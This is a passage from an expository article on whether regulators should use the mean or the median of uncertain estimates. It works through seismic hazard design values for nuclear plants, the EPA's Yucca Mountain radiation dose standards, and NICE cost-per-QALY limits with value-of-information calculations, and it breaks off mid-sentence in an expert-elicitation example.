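A plant that can withstand 0.10 g passes on the median and fails on the mean. Model C has a fifth of the weight but accounts for three-fifths of the mean frequency at 0.10 g.

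"The mean" can refer to two different numbers. Douglas, Ulrich and colleagues (2014), in *Comparison of the Ranges of Uncertainty Captured in Different Seismic-Hazard Studies*, note that some analysts average the frequencies at each level of shaking, which is the correct method, while others average the shaking at each frequency. Analysts rarely state which method they used. In the example, averaging the three design values gives 0.104 g instead of the correct 0.115 g, so a plant built for 0.11 g would pass only if the wrong mean were used. The median is 0.089 g under either method.

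Choosing the mean or the median can also change whether a plant meets the limit on real hazard curves. At Olkiluoto, on Finland's west coast, Mäntyniemi and colleagues put the frequency of shaking above 0.1 g at 0.85 × 10⁻⁵ a year on the median curve and 1.16 × 10⁻⁵ on the mean curve. With a limit of 10⁻⁵ a year, a plant built for 0.1 g would pass on the median and fail on the mean. At the other two sites, Loviisa and Hanhikivi, it would fail on both. These figures come from a sensitivity study, not a licensing decision.

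### The argument for the mean

*The Case for Using Mean Seismic Hazard* (2005), by McGuire, Cornell and Toro, argues that anyone who needs a single representation of the hazard should always use the mean. One reason is that safety goals concern accidents, and shaking matters only because it causes them. To estimate how often earthquakes will melt a reactor core, an analyst divides the possible shaking into bands and calculates

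core-melt frequency = sum over bands of (annual frequency of shaking in the band) × (chance that it melts the core).

In a generic example that Mäntyniemi and colleagues reproduce, shaking between 0.45 g and 0.55 g occurs 0.0011 times a year and has a 50% chance of melting the core, so it adds 0.00055 a year to the core-melt frequency. The total over all levels of shaking is linear in the hazard frequencies, so the mean hazard curve gives the mean core-melt frequency, provided that uncertainty about the earthquakes is independent of uncertainty about the plant's strength. A one-off choice about a probability requires only this mean. Using the median curve does not generally give the median core-melt frequency.

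Unlike medians, means can also be added across hazards. Suppose experts think the accident rate from earthquakes has a 60% chance of being 10⁻⁶ a year and a 40% chance of being 10⁻⁴. They think the same about the rate from high winds, and the two rates are independent. Both medians are 10⁻⁶, and they sum to 2 × 10⁻⁶. But there is a 64% chance that at least one of the rates is the high one, so the median of the total is about 10⁻⁴, about fifty times the sum of the medians. The mean of the total is the sum of the two means, 8.1 × 10⁻⁵.

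Another argument is that the median depends on how analysts classify their uncertainty. They usually separate the randomness of earthquakes, which goes into each curve, from gaps in knowledge, which produce different curves. The National Academies' *Treatment of Uncertainty*, written by a panel of American experts, calls this classification ambiguous. It compares a model in which earthquakes strike at random across a region with one in which they strike on faults in unknown positions. The mean is about the same in both, but the percentiles differ greatly.

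As a simplified example, suppose a region has ten faults, one of them under the plant, and averages one large earthquake every 10,000 years. If each earthquake is equally likely to occur on any fault, the frequency under the plant is 10⁻⁵ per year. If only one fault is active and nobody knows which, there is a 90% chance that the frequency under the plant is zero and a 10% chance that it is 10⁻⁴ per year. The mean is 10⁻⁵ in both cases, but the median drops from 10⁻⁵ to zero.

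The median can also leave out events that a safety study is meant to cover. Mäntyniemi and colleagues give the example of a magnitude 7 earthquake in Finland, which experts might consider plausible but extremely rare. It would get a low weight in the logic tree, and it would not affect the median. McGuire, Cornell and Toro add that analysts should remove an implausible model or reduce its weight, rather than pick a summary that is insensitive to it.

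The National Academies panel accepts the mean only if it is unlikely to change much during the plant's life. If new evidence raises it above the limit, the owner must pay for an expensive retrofit, but a fall in the estimate saves little. An owner who expects the estimate to change should therefore build in extra strength now. The panel suggests showing decision-makers a separate mean curve for each expert, as a rough guide to how far the overall mean might shift.

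### The argument for a percentile

Abrahamson and Bommer argued the opposite in a 2005 opinion note, which Mäntyniemi and colleagues summarise. The note concerned very low annual frequencies, such as those that matter for Swiss nuclear plants. In this range, the mean hazard curve moves to higher percentiles as the frequency falls. At one Finnish site, the mean is closer to the median than to the 84th percentile at 10⁻⁵ a year, roughly midway between them at 10⁻⁶, and closer to the 84th percentile at 10⁻⁷. A regulator that always uses the mean therefore requires more confidence for rarer shaking.

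Abrahamson and Bommer admitted that very high design values alone are not a reason to reject the mean. They argued against it on two other grounds, the meaning of the weights and stability.

In their view, the weights in a logic tree are levels of confidence, not probabilities. An expert who gives an equation a weight of 0.2 may mean she has modest confidence in it, not that it has a 20% chance of being the true one. Several equations may rely on the same recordings, and all the equations may be wrong. If the weights are not probabilities, the weighted average is not an expected value, and the risk calculation no longer justifies using it. A regulator should then decide how much confidence it wants and use the matching percentile.

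The mean is also unstable because it depends heavily on the most severe branches. If Model C's frequencies in the illustrative table were ten times higher, the mean design value would rise from 0.115 g to 0.29 g, while the median would stay at 0.089 g. The mean is sensitive to small changes in weight too. Reducing Model C's weight from 0.2 to 0.1 and giving the difference to Model B lowers the mean frequency at 0.10 g from 1.32 × 10⁻⁵ to exactly 10⁻⁵, just enough for the plant to pass, yet few experts could defend one of those weights over the other.

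McGuire, who favours the mean, has measured this imprecision. He compared the results of different expert teams in past studies and, where there was only one set of weights, varied the weights at random. He found that the standard deviation of the mean frequency was at least 25% of the mean at 10⁻⁴ a year, 30% at 10⁻⁵ and 35% at 10⁻⁶. He suggests treating changes smaller than these as insignificant. If Finnish studies are no more precise, the mean of 1.16 × 10⁻⁵ at Olkiluoto is too close to the limit of 10⁻⁵ to say confidently whether it is above or below it.

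Musson objected to percentiles in another 2005 reply. He argued that a percentile curve represents a single path through the tree, that the assumptions on any one path are very unlikely to all be true, and that choosing such a curve therefore means giving up on probability. The three-model example partly supports him, because its median curve is Model B. But a regulator can use the 84th percentile without believing that any path is true, as long as it believes that 84% of the weight lies at or below that curve.

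The objection about weights also applies to percentiles, because analysts calculate them from the same weights. If a weight of 0.84 is not a probability of 84%, the 84th percentile does not give 84% confidence in the ordinary sense. The mean's instability is a more serious problem, but the median is stable largely because it does not depend on how severe the worst models are, and one of those models may be right. For a limit on the frequency of accidents, the mean is the better summary if the experts have examined the severe branches carefully. A percentile is better when the regulator wants a stated level of confidence that the true frequency is below the limit.

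### One expert and the "pseudo-mean"

The US Department of Energy (DOE) had to deal with an unstable mean around 1990. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) had each run a large study estimating the earthquake hazard at nuclear plants in the central and eastern United States. In its standard on how to use the results, DOE (1992) reported that the two studies' medians generally differed by less than a factor of two.

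The upper parts of the distributions were much further apart. For shaking of 0.20 g, the 85th percentile was about 3.5 times the median in EPRI's study and about 11.2 times the median in Livermore's. Much of the gap came from one participant, "attenuation expert 5", who advised on how shaking weakens with distance. Without that expert, Livermore's ratio fell to 7.2.

If the distribution is lognormal, the mean is about twice the median at a ratio of 3.5, about six times the median at 7.2, and about fifteen times at 11.2. On that assumption, including one expert multiplies Livermore's mean by about 2.5.

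In its standard, DOE still tells analysts to use the mean curve, not the median, wherever a rule requires a single curve. If they doubt that the existing means are realistic, it has them develop a "pseudo-mean" that does not rely on percentiles below the 15th or above the 85th. The working group started from the two median curves, which it considered the most stable results, and derived a correction factor from the ratios it had observed between the studies and between percentiles.

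*Comparison of epistemic uncertainty captured in probabilistic seismic hazard assessments* (Aldama-Bustos and Douglas, 2026) describes an approach that Cornell proposed in an appendix to the standard. A site's median curve is multiplied by a mean-to-median ratio taken from studies that measured uncertainty more reliably. One extreme expert at the site therefore has little influence on the result, called the pseudo-mean. For example, if the median frequency at the site is 2 × 10⁻⁵ and the ratio from the other studies is 2, the pseudo-mean is 4 × 10⁻⁵.

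The method keeps the mean as the target but assumes that uncertainty at the site is typical. This assumption is reasonable when most of the tail comes from one person's opinion that nobody can check. It would give the wrong answer at a site with an unusual danger that only one expert has recognised.

The disagreement between the two studies also led to the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC), whose 1997 guidelines set out formal ways to collect and weigh expert judgements, at four levels of effort. Ake, of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, warns that failing to capture uncertainty can bias the mean, and the result can be a mean that is too low. Under a mean-based rule, a plant's owner can lower the design value by paying for research that narrows the experts' uncertainty. But the owner would also benefit from a study that understates that uncertainty, so independent review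 matters more than under a median-based rule.

### How far apart the mean and median are

Aldama-Bustos and Douglas compared thirty studies of individual sites in Europe, North America, Brazil, South Africa and Japan. Twenty-nine concerned nuclear facilities and one concerned an offshore oil platform. They included only studies with public results that reported the mean and at least two percentiles. They compared each study's results at up to four annual frequencies, from 1 in 475 to 1 in 100,000, and for up to three measures of shaking: peak ground acceleration and the response of structures that sway with periods of 0.2 and 1 second.

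The ratio of the mean level of shaking to the median level at the same annual frequency was mostly between 1.0 and 1.5, with a cluster around 1.2, but a few studies had ratios two or three times higher. Valentini and Beltran's earlier comparison of 33 studies found a similar range.

Aldama-Bustos and Douglas expected experts to disagree more about rarer shaking, but the spread between percentiles stayed almost constant as the annual frequency fell. At some sites the mean-to-median ratio still rose sharply. A formula they use, which earlier work by Toro had set out, helps to explain why. It can be rearranged as

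R = exp(kσ²/2),

where R is the mean-to-median ratio for shaking, σ is the standard deviation of the experts' uncertainty about the logarithm of shaking, and k is the steepness of the hazard curve on logarithmic axes. In these studies k ranged from about 1.5 to 3.5, and σ was mostly between 0.3 and 0.6. The next table applies the formula to a typical spread and to a spread of 0.8, close to the value for hard rock at Hanford in Washington State.

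| Spread σ | Steepness k | Mean ÷ median shaking | Percentile at which the mean lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.21 | 65th |
| 0.5 | 3.5 | 1.55 | 81st |
| 0.8 | 1.5 | 1.62 | 73rd |
| 0.8 | 3.5 | 3.06 | 92nd |

Hazard curves usually become steeper at lower frequencies. The mean's climb through the percentiles, which worried Abrahamson and Bommer, can therefore happen even if the experts are just as certain about the level of rare shaking as they are about common shaking.

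The gap also depends on the kind of shaking and the region. Experts' uncertainty was generally greatest for peak ground acceleration and smallest for the 0.2-second response, though the differences were small. It tended to be greater in geologically stable regions, which have fewer earthquakes to learn from. In the Finnish study, the mean peak acceleration at 10⁻⁵ a year was 21% above the median at Olkiluoto, 28% at Hanhikivi and 47% at Loviisa. Across all the annual frequencies and kinds of shaking that Mäntyniemi and colleagues examined, the mean was 1.14 to 2.17 times the median, with the highest ratios for slow vibrations.

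One of the studies, Livermore's for the Vogtle plant in Georgia, was done before the SSHAC guidelines and had roughly twice the average spread. A 2014 study of the same site was not an outlier. At the other extreme, a study of the Krško plant in Slovenia had a spread of only about 0.1 for peak ground acceleration, perhaps partly because the region has a large earthquake catalogue.

Aldama-Bustos and Douglas consider the mean-to-median ratio a poor measure of uncertainty because a few extreme branches can change it greatly. It is still the right number for judging whether the choice between the mean and the median matters. If the ratio is 1.2, a plant that can withstand shaking 20% above the median design value meets a requirement based on either one.

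### What regulators require

DOE's standard requires the mean for DOE sites. Mäntyniemi and colleagues report that practice varies elsewhere, based on an international survey that Finland coordinated between 2015 and 2018. Belgium and Switzerland used the mean at 10⁻⁴ a year. Germany used 10⁻⁵ a year nationwide, but took the 84th percentile in the north and the median in the south.

In Finland, the nuclear regulator STUK's 2019 guide YVL B.7 bases the design value on the median at a frequency of 10⁻⁵ a year and sets a minimum of 0.1 g. It also requires plants to prepare for rarer earthquakes, for which STUK's explanatory memorandum suggests using a frequency of about 10⁻⁷ a year.

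The median is usually less cautious than the mean here, but Finland's median-based rule is still far stricter than the mean at 10⁻⁴ that Belgium and Switzerland used. Mäntyniemi and colleagues calculated that a mean-based rule would need a target frequency of 1.27 × 10⁻⁵ at Olkiluoto, 1.57 × 10⁻⁵ at Hanhikivi and 1.62 × 10⁻⁵ at Loviisa to give the same design shaking. A rule's strictness depends on both the summary and the target frequency, so comparing only the summaries can be misleading.

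Finland could not switch to the mean without changing some design values. A single national rule based on the mean at 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ would slightly lower the required shaking at Olkiluoto and slightly raise it at the other two sites. Using the mean but keeping the frequency at 10⁻⁵ would raise the required shaking by 16–28% at Olkiluoto, 41–49% at Loviisa and 23–54% at Hanhikivi, depending on the speed of the vibration. For the rarer earthquakes at 10⁻⁷, the required shaking at Hanhikivi could double.

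The minimum design value of 0.1 g would reduce the effect of switching from the median to the mean. Burck and Välikangas (2022), in *Regulations in Finland for seismic design of nuclear facilities*, report that the calculated design value at sites in southern Finland is below 0.1 g, so the minimum applies there. The frequencies for Olkiluoto imply a design value of roughly 0.09 g using the median and 0.11 g using the mean. With the minimum in place, switching to the mean would raise the requirement only from 0.10 g to about 0.11 g.

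Finland has used the median since at least 2005, when *The Seismic Site Hazard Assessment for OL3 NPP in Finland* (Varpasuo, 2005) described the median at a return period of 100,000 years as the basis in the country's code. Mäntyniemi and colleagues still described the 2019 guide as current in January 2023. Finland has since begun to replace its nuclear energy legislation, and World Nuclear News' *Finland looks to reform nuclear energy legislation* reports that STUK's regulations would be completely reformed at the same pace. The reform gives the regulator an opportunity to reconsider the median, and STUK's *Renewal of Finnish Nuclear Energy Legislation and Regulations* gives 2028 as the target for the new rules to take effect.

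## The Yucca Mountain dose limit: a regulator changes its summary

Finland may still switch from the median to the mean, as the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) did while writing radiation limits for Yucca Mountain, the Nevada site where the Department of Energy (DOE) proposed to bury spent nuclear fuel and other highly radioactive waste. EPA's *Public Health and Environmental Radiation Protection Standards for Yucca Mountain, Nevada* (2005), a proposed rule, would have applied the dose limit for the distant future to the median of many simulated doses. The final rule, issued in 2008, applies a lower limit to the mean.

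EPA needed a new rule because its first, from 2001, set a dose limit for only 10,000 years. Congress had required the standards to be "based upon and consistent with" the advice of the National Academy of Sciences. The Academy had recommended testing the repository at the time of greatest risk, which could be hundreds of thousands of years away, so a federal court struck down the 10,000-year cut-off in 2004. EPA kept its original limit for the early period and added one for the later period.

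| | First 10,000 years | 10,000 to 1 million years |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 proposal | Mean, 15 millirem a year | Median, 350 millirem a year |
| 2008 final rule | Mean, 15 millirem a year | Mean, 100 millirem a year |

A millirem is a unit of radiation dose. Americans receive an average of about 300 millirems a year from natural sources, according to the estimate EPA used. The limits protect a hypothetical resident of Amargosa Valley, near the site, whose way of life puts her among the most exposed people in the area.

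### From inputs to simulated doses

Nobody can measure a dose hundreds of thousands of years ahead, so DOE simulates it. Each run of the model draws a value for every uncertain input, such as how fast the waste containers corrode, and calculates the resident's dose over time. DOE's earlier studies used about 300 runs and treated them as equally likely. The doses from these runs form a distribution at each future date.

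Only some of the inputs come from expert judgement. EPA's final rule, *Public Health and Environmental Radiation Protection Standards for Yucca Mountain, Nevada* (2008), gives a measured rate of movement for the nearest potentially significant fault of about 0.02 millimetres a year, or 20 metres in a million years. DOE estimates container lifetimes by extrapolating laboratory corrosion tests far beyond any practical experience. Regulators prescribed other inputs. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which decides whether to license the repository, specified how much water would seep through the rock in the later period. The draft rule in *Implementation of a Dose Standard After 10,000 Years* (Borchardt 2008) would require DOE to draw this flow from a probability distribution running from 10 to 100 millimetres a year, with a mean of 37.

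Expert judgement matters most clearly for volcanoes. DOE asked a panel of specialists how likely a future eruption is to break through the repository. Eruptions near the site clustered around 1 million and 4 million years ago, but this record does not directly give that probability. Published estimates range from 1 in a million a year to about 1 in 2 billion. The rule lets DOE ignore events with an annual probability below 1 in 100 million, which falls within that range.

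Doses vary over time as well as between runs, so reducing them to one number takes two steps. Under the final rule, DOE averages the runs at each date, then compares the highest average with the limit. Suppose there are only three runs, and the dose reaches 300 millirem at 200,000 years in the first, 400,000 years in the second and 600,000 years in the third, and is zero at all other times. The mean never exceeds 100 millirem and the median is zero at every date, even though every run reaches 300.

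One commenter wanted EPA to average the peaks of the individual runs instead, which would give 300 millirem here. In its *Response to Comments* (2008), EPA doubted that that average would correctly represent the risk to an individual. EPA seems right, because someone alive at one of those three dates would have a one in three chance of receiving 300 millirem, an expected dose of 100.

### Why EPA first chose the median

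EPA worried that over such long periods a few extreme runs could dominate the mean. Analysts often handle uncertainty by choosing pessimistic inputs, and a run that combines many of them can produce a very high but physically improbable dose. In DOE's simulations of early volcanic eruptions and of people drilling into the repository, the mean exceeded the 95th percentile at some dates. This can happen when very few runs produce a large dose. If 3 runs in 100 give 1,000 millirem and the rest give nothing, the mean is 30 millirem and the 95th percentile is zero.

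The agency wanted a measure of "central tendency" that very high or very low doses would not strongly affect. It considered the geometric mean, which averages the logarithms of the doses and converts the result back, but tiny doses can distort it. If nine runs give 100 millirem and the tenth gives 10⁻²⁰ millirem, the geometric mean is only 0.63 millirem. A dose of zero has no logarithm. The median avoids these problems and works for a distribution of any shape.

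EPA kept the mean for the first 10,000 years because it expected fewer extreme results in that period and because its general rule for waste repositories already used the mean. It set the later limit at 350 millirem, roughly the difference between the natural radiation doses in Amargosa Valley and in Colorado. An Amargosa Valley resident exposed at the limit would therefore receive no more radiation in total than someone living in Colorado today.

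DOE supported the median, arguing that extreme doses come from the tails of the input distributions, where analysts have the least confidence. It also noted that a run giving 1,000 millirem affects the mean a million times as much as an equally likely run giving 0.001 millirem.

That influence is appropriate because EPA's standards treat cancer risk as proportional to dose, the straight-line case where only the mean matters. EPA's conversion factor is 5.75 fatal cancers per 10,000 rem (a rem is 1,000 millirem). At a mean of 100 millirem, the annual risk of a fatal cancer is therefore about 1 in 17,000, whereas a median of 100 millirem could correspond to almost any higher risk.

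### The objections and the legal reason for the change

Most commenters opposed the median. The State of Nevada pointed out that the repository would pass if 151 of 300 runs gave doses below 350 millirem and the other 149 gave doses that would kill everyone living nearby. Nevada added that DOE would have little reason to investigate its worst runs, because they would barely affect the median.

Another critic, the campaign group Nuclear Information and Resource Service, said the simulations DOE had used to recommend the site gave a mean dose of about 600 millirem at the peak and a median of about 200. With a limit of 350 millirem, the repository would fail on the mean but pass on the median. The group accused EPA of choosing the median to keep the site licensable. DOE used a later model for its licence application of June 2008.

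The Institute for Energy and Environmental Research challenged EPA's evidence that the mean was unstable. The mean had exceeded the 95th percentile only in simulations of early disruptive events. At the time of the highest doses, when ordinary corrosion and water flow mattered most, the peak 95th percentile was more than four times the peak mean. A few extreme runs therefore did not determine the mean in the period the new limit was meant to cover.

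Another commenter was concerned about rare disasters. An event needs an annual probability of about 7 in 10 million to have an even chance of happening within a million years. A rarer event is absent from most runs, so it has little effect on the median, however large the dose. Nearly all of the published range of probabilities for volcanic disruption is below that level. EPA replied that an event at the rule's cut-off of 1 in 100 million would appear in a few runs at most, whichever summary it used. This is true, but the doses in those runs would still be included in the mean.

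EPA changed the summary mainly because of a sentence in the Academy's 1995 report recommending that "the mean values of calculations" be compared with the standards. The proposal had wrongly stated that the Academy had not specified a measure. DOE argued that the sentence was only a policy suggestion, made in a comparison with the older 10,000-year rule. EPA rejected that reading because the law required consistency with the Academy's recommendations. It concluded that using the mean at all times was "straightforward and clearly consistent" with them, so it saw no need to answer the technical case for the median and left the statistical arguments unsettled. The reversal is therefore weak evidence that the agency came to think the median was statistically wrong.

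EPA changed the limit for separate reasons. Commenters objected to treating natural radiation as a safe level for an engineered facility. The natural dose in Amargosa Valley was also hard to estimate, partly because about 90% of residents live in mobile homes, which affects how much radon, a radioactive gas, they breathe indoors. EPA instead adopted 100 millirem, a widely used international limit for public exposure that it had considered but not chosen in 2005. Critics replied that this limit is meant to cover all artificial sources combined, apart from medical and some other special exposures. EPA allotted the entire limit to the repository because other sources in the area were negligible.

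Nevada asked a federal court to review the final standards in October 2008. NRC staff drafted matching licensing rules that used the mean and the 100-millirem limit, and NRC (2009) issued the final version in March. EPA's *Public Health and Environmental Radiation Protection Standards for Yucca Mountain, Nevada*, a web page last updated in March 2026, lists the 2008 standards as current.

### How growing uncertainty separates the two summaries

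EPA justified a looser limit for the later period partly by simulating a hypothetical repository with just enough failed containers to give a mean dose of 15 millirem at 10,000 years, the most the rule allows. It then let no more containers fail and followed the doses to their peak. The spread between the 5th and 95th percentiles of dose grew about a hundredfold, entirely because of uncertainty about the natural surroundings, such as the rock and groundwater. A real repository would add uncertainty about when the remaining containers fail.

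EPA concluded that models of the far future cannot reliably distinguish small differences in dose. How the gap between the mean and the median changes depends on how the spread of doses grew. If the doses at 10,000 years are lognormal with a mean of 15 millirem, and the 95th percentile is ten times the 5th, the median is about 12 millirem.

- If every dose rises a hundredfold, the spread in millirem also rises a hundredfold. The mean becomes 1,500 and the median about 1,170, so the mean is still only 1.3 times the median.
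- If the ratio between the two percentiles rises a hundredfold, from 10 to 1,000, the mean becomes about nine times the median.

EPA measured the difference between the mean and the median in millirem. Part of the hundredfold growth in that difference reflects larger doses, which rose to several hundred millirem, so the figure alone does not show how much the mean increased relative to the median.

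David Kocher, who commented on the proposal, thought that a ratio of 1,000 between the 95th and 5th percentiles was probably too low for Yucca Mountain. With a ratio of 10,000, the mean would be about 50 times the median. The DOE figures that critics cited imply a smaller ratio. If those doses were lognormal, a mean three times the median would put the 95th percentile at about 130 times the 5th. EPA had proposed the median for the later period because uncertainty was greatest then, but in skewed distributions like these, the median understates the average risk most when uncertainty is greatest.

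### Choosing the limit and the summary together

Suppose that 300 runs give these doses at the time of the highest mean:

- 180 runs give 20 millirem
- 90 runs give 200 millirem
- 30 runs give 1,500 millirem

The median is 20 millirem, far below the proposed limit of 350. The mean is

(180 × 20 + 90 × 200 + 30 × 1,500) ÷ 300 = 222 millirem,

which is more than twice the final limit of 100. At that mean, the resident's annual risk of a fatal cancer is about 1 in 7,800. Someone who converted the median into a risk would put it at about 1 in 87,000.

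The next table applies all four combinations of limit and summary to this repository, two variations of it, and the DOE results that critics cited. Doses are in millirem a year.

| Simulated repository | Median | Mean | Median under 350 (2005) | Mean under 350 | Median under 100 | Mean under 100 (2008) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 20 | 222 | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| The same, but the worst 30 runs give 5,000 | 20 | 572 | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
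| Every run gives 120 | 120 | 120 | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| DOE's earlier results | 200 | 600 | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail |

All four repositories pass the proposed test and fail the final one. In the first case, the result changed only because EPA changed both the limit and the summary. In the second, the new summary alone was enough to change it, and in the third, the new limit alone was enough.

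No fixed factor converts a median limit to a mean limit, because the ratio of mean to median depends on the shape of the distribution. A median limit of 350 allows a mean of up to 350 if the doses are symmetric, 1,050 if the mean is three times the median, and about 3,200 if it is nine times the median. The final test is therefore 3.5, 10.5 or about 32 times as strict as the proposed one, respectively.

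The same problem made the proposal's two periods hard to compare. The later limit was nominally 23 times the earlier one (350 against 15), but Nevada calculated that, with a mean three times the median, it was effectively about 70 times as high. A regulator that uses a median can still be strict, as Finland's is, but it has to know roughly how skewed the results will be before it picks the limit. With a limit on the mean, it can state in advance the average risk it accepts.

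### "Reasonable expectation"

To license the repository, NRC must find a "reasonable expectation", based on the full record, that it will meet the standard. A mean below the limit isn't enough, but NRC doesn't need proof, which is impossible over a million years. EPA calls the mean the primary indicator and expects NRC to examine the data, assumptions and models behind it, even when the mean is far below the limit. NRC may also allow for the greater uncertainty of projections into the distant future.

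Such a review is another way to deal with the implausible runs that worried EPA in 2005. Kocher argued that NRC could judge for itself whether the highest doses were reasonable. In the 300-run example, suppose the 30 worst runs all depend on a type of container damage that further tests show to be impossible. Removing them lowers the mean from 222 to 80 millirem, and the repository passes. If nobody can find a good reason to reject those runs, they stay in and the repository fails. If the median were used, the repository would pass in both cases, so nobody would have to find out whether the runs should be rejected.

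The review also matters when the mean is low. Greater uncertainty usually raised the mean in the earthquake studies, but uncertainty about timing can lower it. The highest mean would be 300 millirem if the three runs described earlier all peaked on the same date, but it is only 100 because they peak on different dates. An applicant who is less sure when the containers will fail can therefore report a lower dose.

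International reviewers of DOE's model had already warned about this effect, known as risk dilution, in which wider input ranges make the projected risk look smaller. A commenter asked EPA to tell NRC how to correct for it. EPA declined to prescribe a method, saying it was NRC's job to check that DOE's input ranges were neither too cautious nor too optimistic.

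## Cost-effectiveness limits for medical treatments

EPA chose the mean for a legal reason and left the statistical argument unresolved. Health economists have addressed that argument for another limit, the most a health service should pay for a given improvement in health.

They measure the improvement in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), which are years of life weighted by health. A year in full health counts as 1, so a treatment that raises a patient's weight from 0.5 to 0.7 for five years gains her one QALY. The analyst compares a new treatment with the one it would replace:

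cost per QALY gained = extra cost ÷ extra QALYs.

The health service funds the treatment if the result is below the limit. Because the budget is fixed, the limit is meant to reflect what the same money would achieve for other patients.

### The limit in England

In England, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) decides which treatments the National Health Service (NHS) must fund. Its manual, NICE (2022), last updated in March 2026, sets a range of £25,000 to £35,000 per QALY. The previous range was £20,000 to £30,000. The government chose the increase and has also changed the regulations to let ministers set the standard limit themselves (UK government, 2026). NICE expects to approve three to five more medicines a year as a result, on top of the about 70 treatments it already recommends.

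Below £25,000, a committee normally bases its decision on the cost-effectiveness estimate. Above that figure, it also considers how certain the estimate is, any benefits that QALYs miss and the effect on health inequalities. Above £35,000, it needs an increasingly strong case, so the range is not a strict cut-off. Treatments for some very rare diseases have a separate limit that starts at £100,000. The examples below use £30,000, the top of the old range and the middle of the new one.

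These estimates often use experts' judgements. *Reference Case Methods for Expert Elicitation in Health Care Decision Making* cites a review that found such judgements in 23 of 25 company submissions to NICE.

### Why the analyst should not average the ratio

Suppose a drug costs £12,000 more per patient than the existing treatment. Experts think the average gain per patient is equally likely to be 1 QALY or 0.2 QALYs.

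| | Extra cost | QALYs gained | Cost per QALY | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug works well | £12,000 | 1.0 | £12,000 | £18,000 |
| Drug works poorly | £12,000 | 0.2 | £60,000 | −£6,000 |
| Average of the two rows | £12,000 | 0.6 | £36,000 | £6,000 |

The average of the two ratios is £36,000 per QALY, which is above the whole range, so the NHS would refuse the drug. But the average cost divided by the average gain is £12,000 ÷ 0.6 = £20,000 per QALY, which is below the whole range, so the NHS would fund it. The second method is correct. Treating 1,000 patients would cost £12 million and gain an expected 600 QALYs, while the same money spent elsewhere at £30,000 per QALY would gain only 400. The average of the ratios is misleading because it gives both outcomes equal weight, although the good one produces five times as many QALYs.

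Averaging the ratio can also make a bad drug look good. If a £12,000 drug is equally likely to gain a patient 0.6 QALYs or lose them 0.3, the expected gain is 0.15 QALYs, at a cost of £80,000 per QALY. But the ratios for the two outcomes are £20,000 and −£40,000, and their average, −£10,000, looks like a saving.

Net benefit, the last column of the table, avoids the problem by converting health into money before any averaging. *A new approach for sample size calculation in cost-effectiveness studies* gives the formula

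B = E × λ − C,

where E is the health gain, λ is the limit and C is the cost. Net benefit changes in a straight line with both cost and QALYs, so only their means matter. As long as the expected gain is positive, the mean net benefit is above zero exactly when the average cost divided by the average gain is below the limit.

NICE asks for expected costs and expected QALYs separately. Where it helps, it also asks for net benefit in units of health, which is the QALYs gained minus those the money would have bought elsewhere. For the drug in the table, the net benefit is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 QALYs per patient at a limit of £30,000, and 0.12 and 0.26 at the two ends of the range.

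The mean is the right summary of the results, but putting the mean of each input into a model doesn't always produce the mean result. Suppose a drug costs £2,000 a year until the patient relapses, and the annual chance of relapse is equally likely to be 10% or 50%. Treatment lasts an average of 10 years in the first case and 2 years in the second, so the expected cost is £12,000. A single calculation with the mean chance of 30% gives 3.3 years and £6,700. NICE therefore prefers analysts to draw the inputs at random many times and average the results, unless the model is linear.

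### Claxton's argument

Claxton (1999), in *The irrelevance of inference*, argued that a health service should choose the treatment with the highest expected net benefit, whether or not its advantage is statistically significant. The NHS has to give patients one treatment or the other, and keeping the old one can also be a mistake. Requiring significance favours the existing treatment only because it came first. The drug in the table has an even chance of being poor value, so it would fail any conventional significance test, but refusing it would lose an expected 0.2 QALYs per patient, or 200 per 1,000 patients.

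For the same reason, the NHS should decide by whether a treatment's mean net benefit is above zero, not by whether the treatment is more likely than not to be cost-effective, which depends on the median. Suppose the £12,000 drug has a 30% chance of gaining 2 QALYs and a 70% chance of gaining 0.2. Its median net benefit is −£6,000, but its mean is £10,200, so the NHS should fund it even though it will probably be poor value. NICE asks companies to report the probability that a treatment is cost-effective, which is useful for judging how secure a decision is.

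In Claxton's approach, the spread of the distribution determines whether to gather more evidence. *Decision curve analysis* also separates that question from the immediate choice, using the example of a statistician choosing between two bus routes. She should take the route that looks better now, and may then collect data on bus times for her next trip.

### The expected value of perfect information

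To judge whether more evidence is worth having, analysts start with the expected value of perfect information (EVPI). It is the expected net benefit of choosing after learning the truth, minus the expected net benefit of the best choice available now:

EVPI = E[max B] − max E[B].

In the first term, the decision-maker picks the better option for each possible outcome and then averages. In the second, she averages first and picks one option for all outcomes.

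For the drug in the table, the best choice now is to fund it, with an expected net benefit of £6,000 per patient. If the NHS knew how well the drug works, it would fund it when it works well, for a net benefit of £18,000, and refuse it when it works poorly, for a net benefit of zero. The average is £9,000, which is £3,000 more than the expected net benefit of funding it now, so the EVPI is £3,000 per patient. A drug certain to gain 0.6 QALYs would have the same expected net benefit and get the same funding decision, but its EVPI would be zero.

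The total depends on how many people the decision affects. With 10,000 future patients it is £30 million, the most that any study of this drug could be worth. Real studies are worth less because they can be wrong. If a study gives the right answer 80% of the time, an unfavourable result lowers the expected net benefit to −£1,200 per patient, so the NHS would refuse the drug. Such a study is worth £600 per patient, or £6 million in total. A study that is right only 70% of the time is worth nothing, because the NHS would fund the drug whatever the result. *A Pragmatic Bayesian Adaptive Trial Design Based on the Value of Information* applies this reasoning during a trial, which collects more data only while the expected gain from doing so exceeds the cost.

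EVPI differs from Henrion's expected value of including uncertainty, which measures the loss from ignoring uncertainty. A decision-maker who treated this drug's mean gain of 0.6 QALYs as certain would still make the best choice on current evidence, so Henrion's measure is zero, even though resolving the uncertainty would be worth £3,000 per patient.

### Six experts and one missing number

Grigore, Peters and colleagues (2016), in *A comparison of two methods for expert elicitation in health technology assessments*, examined how much such results depend on how experts are questioned. They used an existing model comparing two drugs for advanced prostate cancer, degarelix and triptorelin. Triptorelin causes an initial surge of testosterone, which can lead to spinal cord compression. The share of patients with this complication who become paraplegic was a required input to the model, but it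 was not available in the literature. The original analysis treated every share from 0 to 1 as equally likely.

Grigore and colleagues invited 27 cancer specialists and urologists. Seven gave interviews and six completed the task. Each answered the same question by two methods, in random order:

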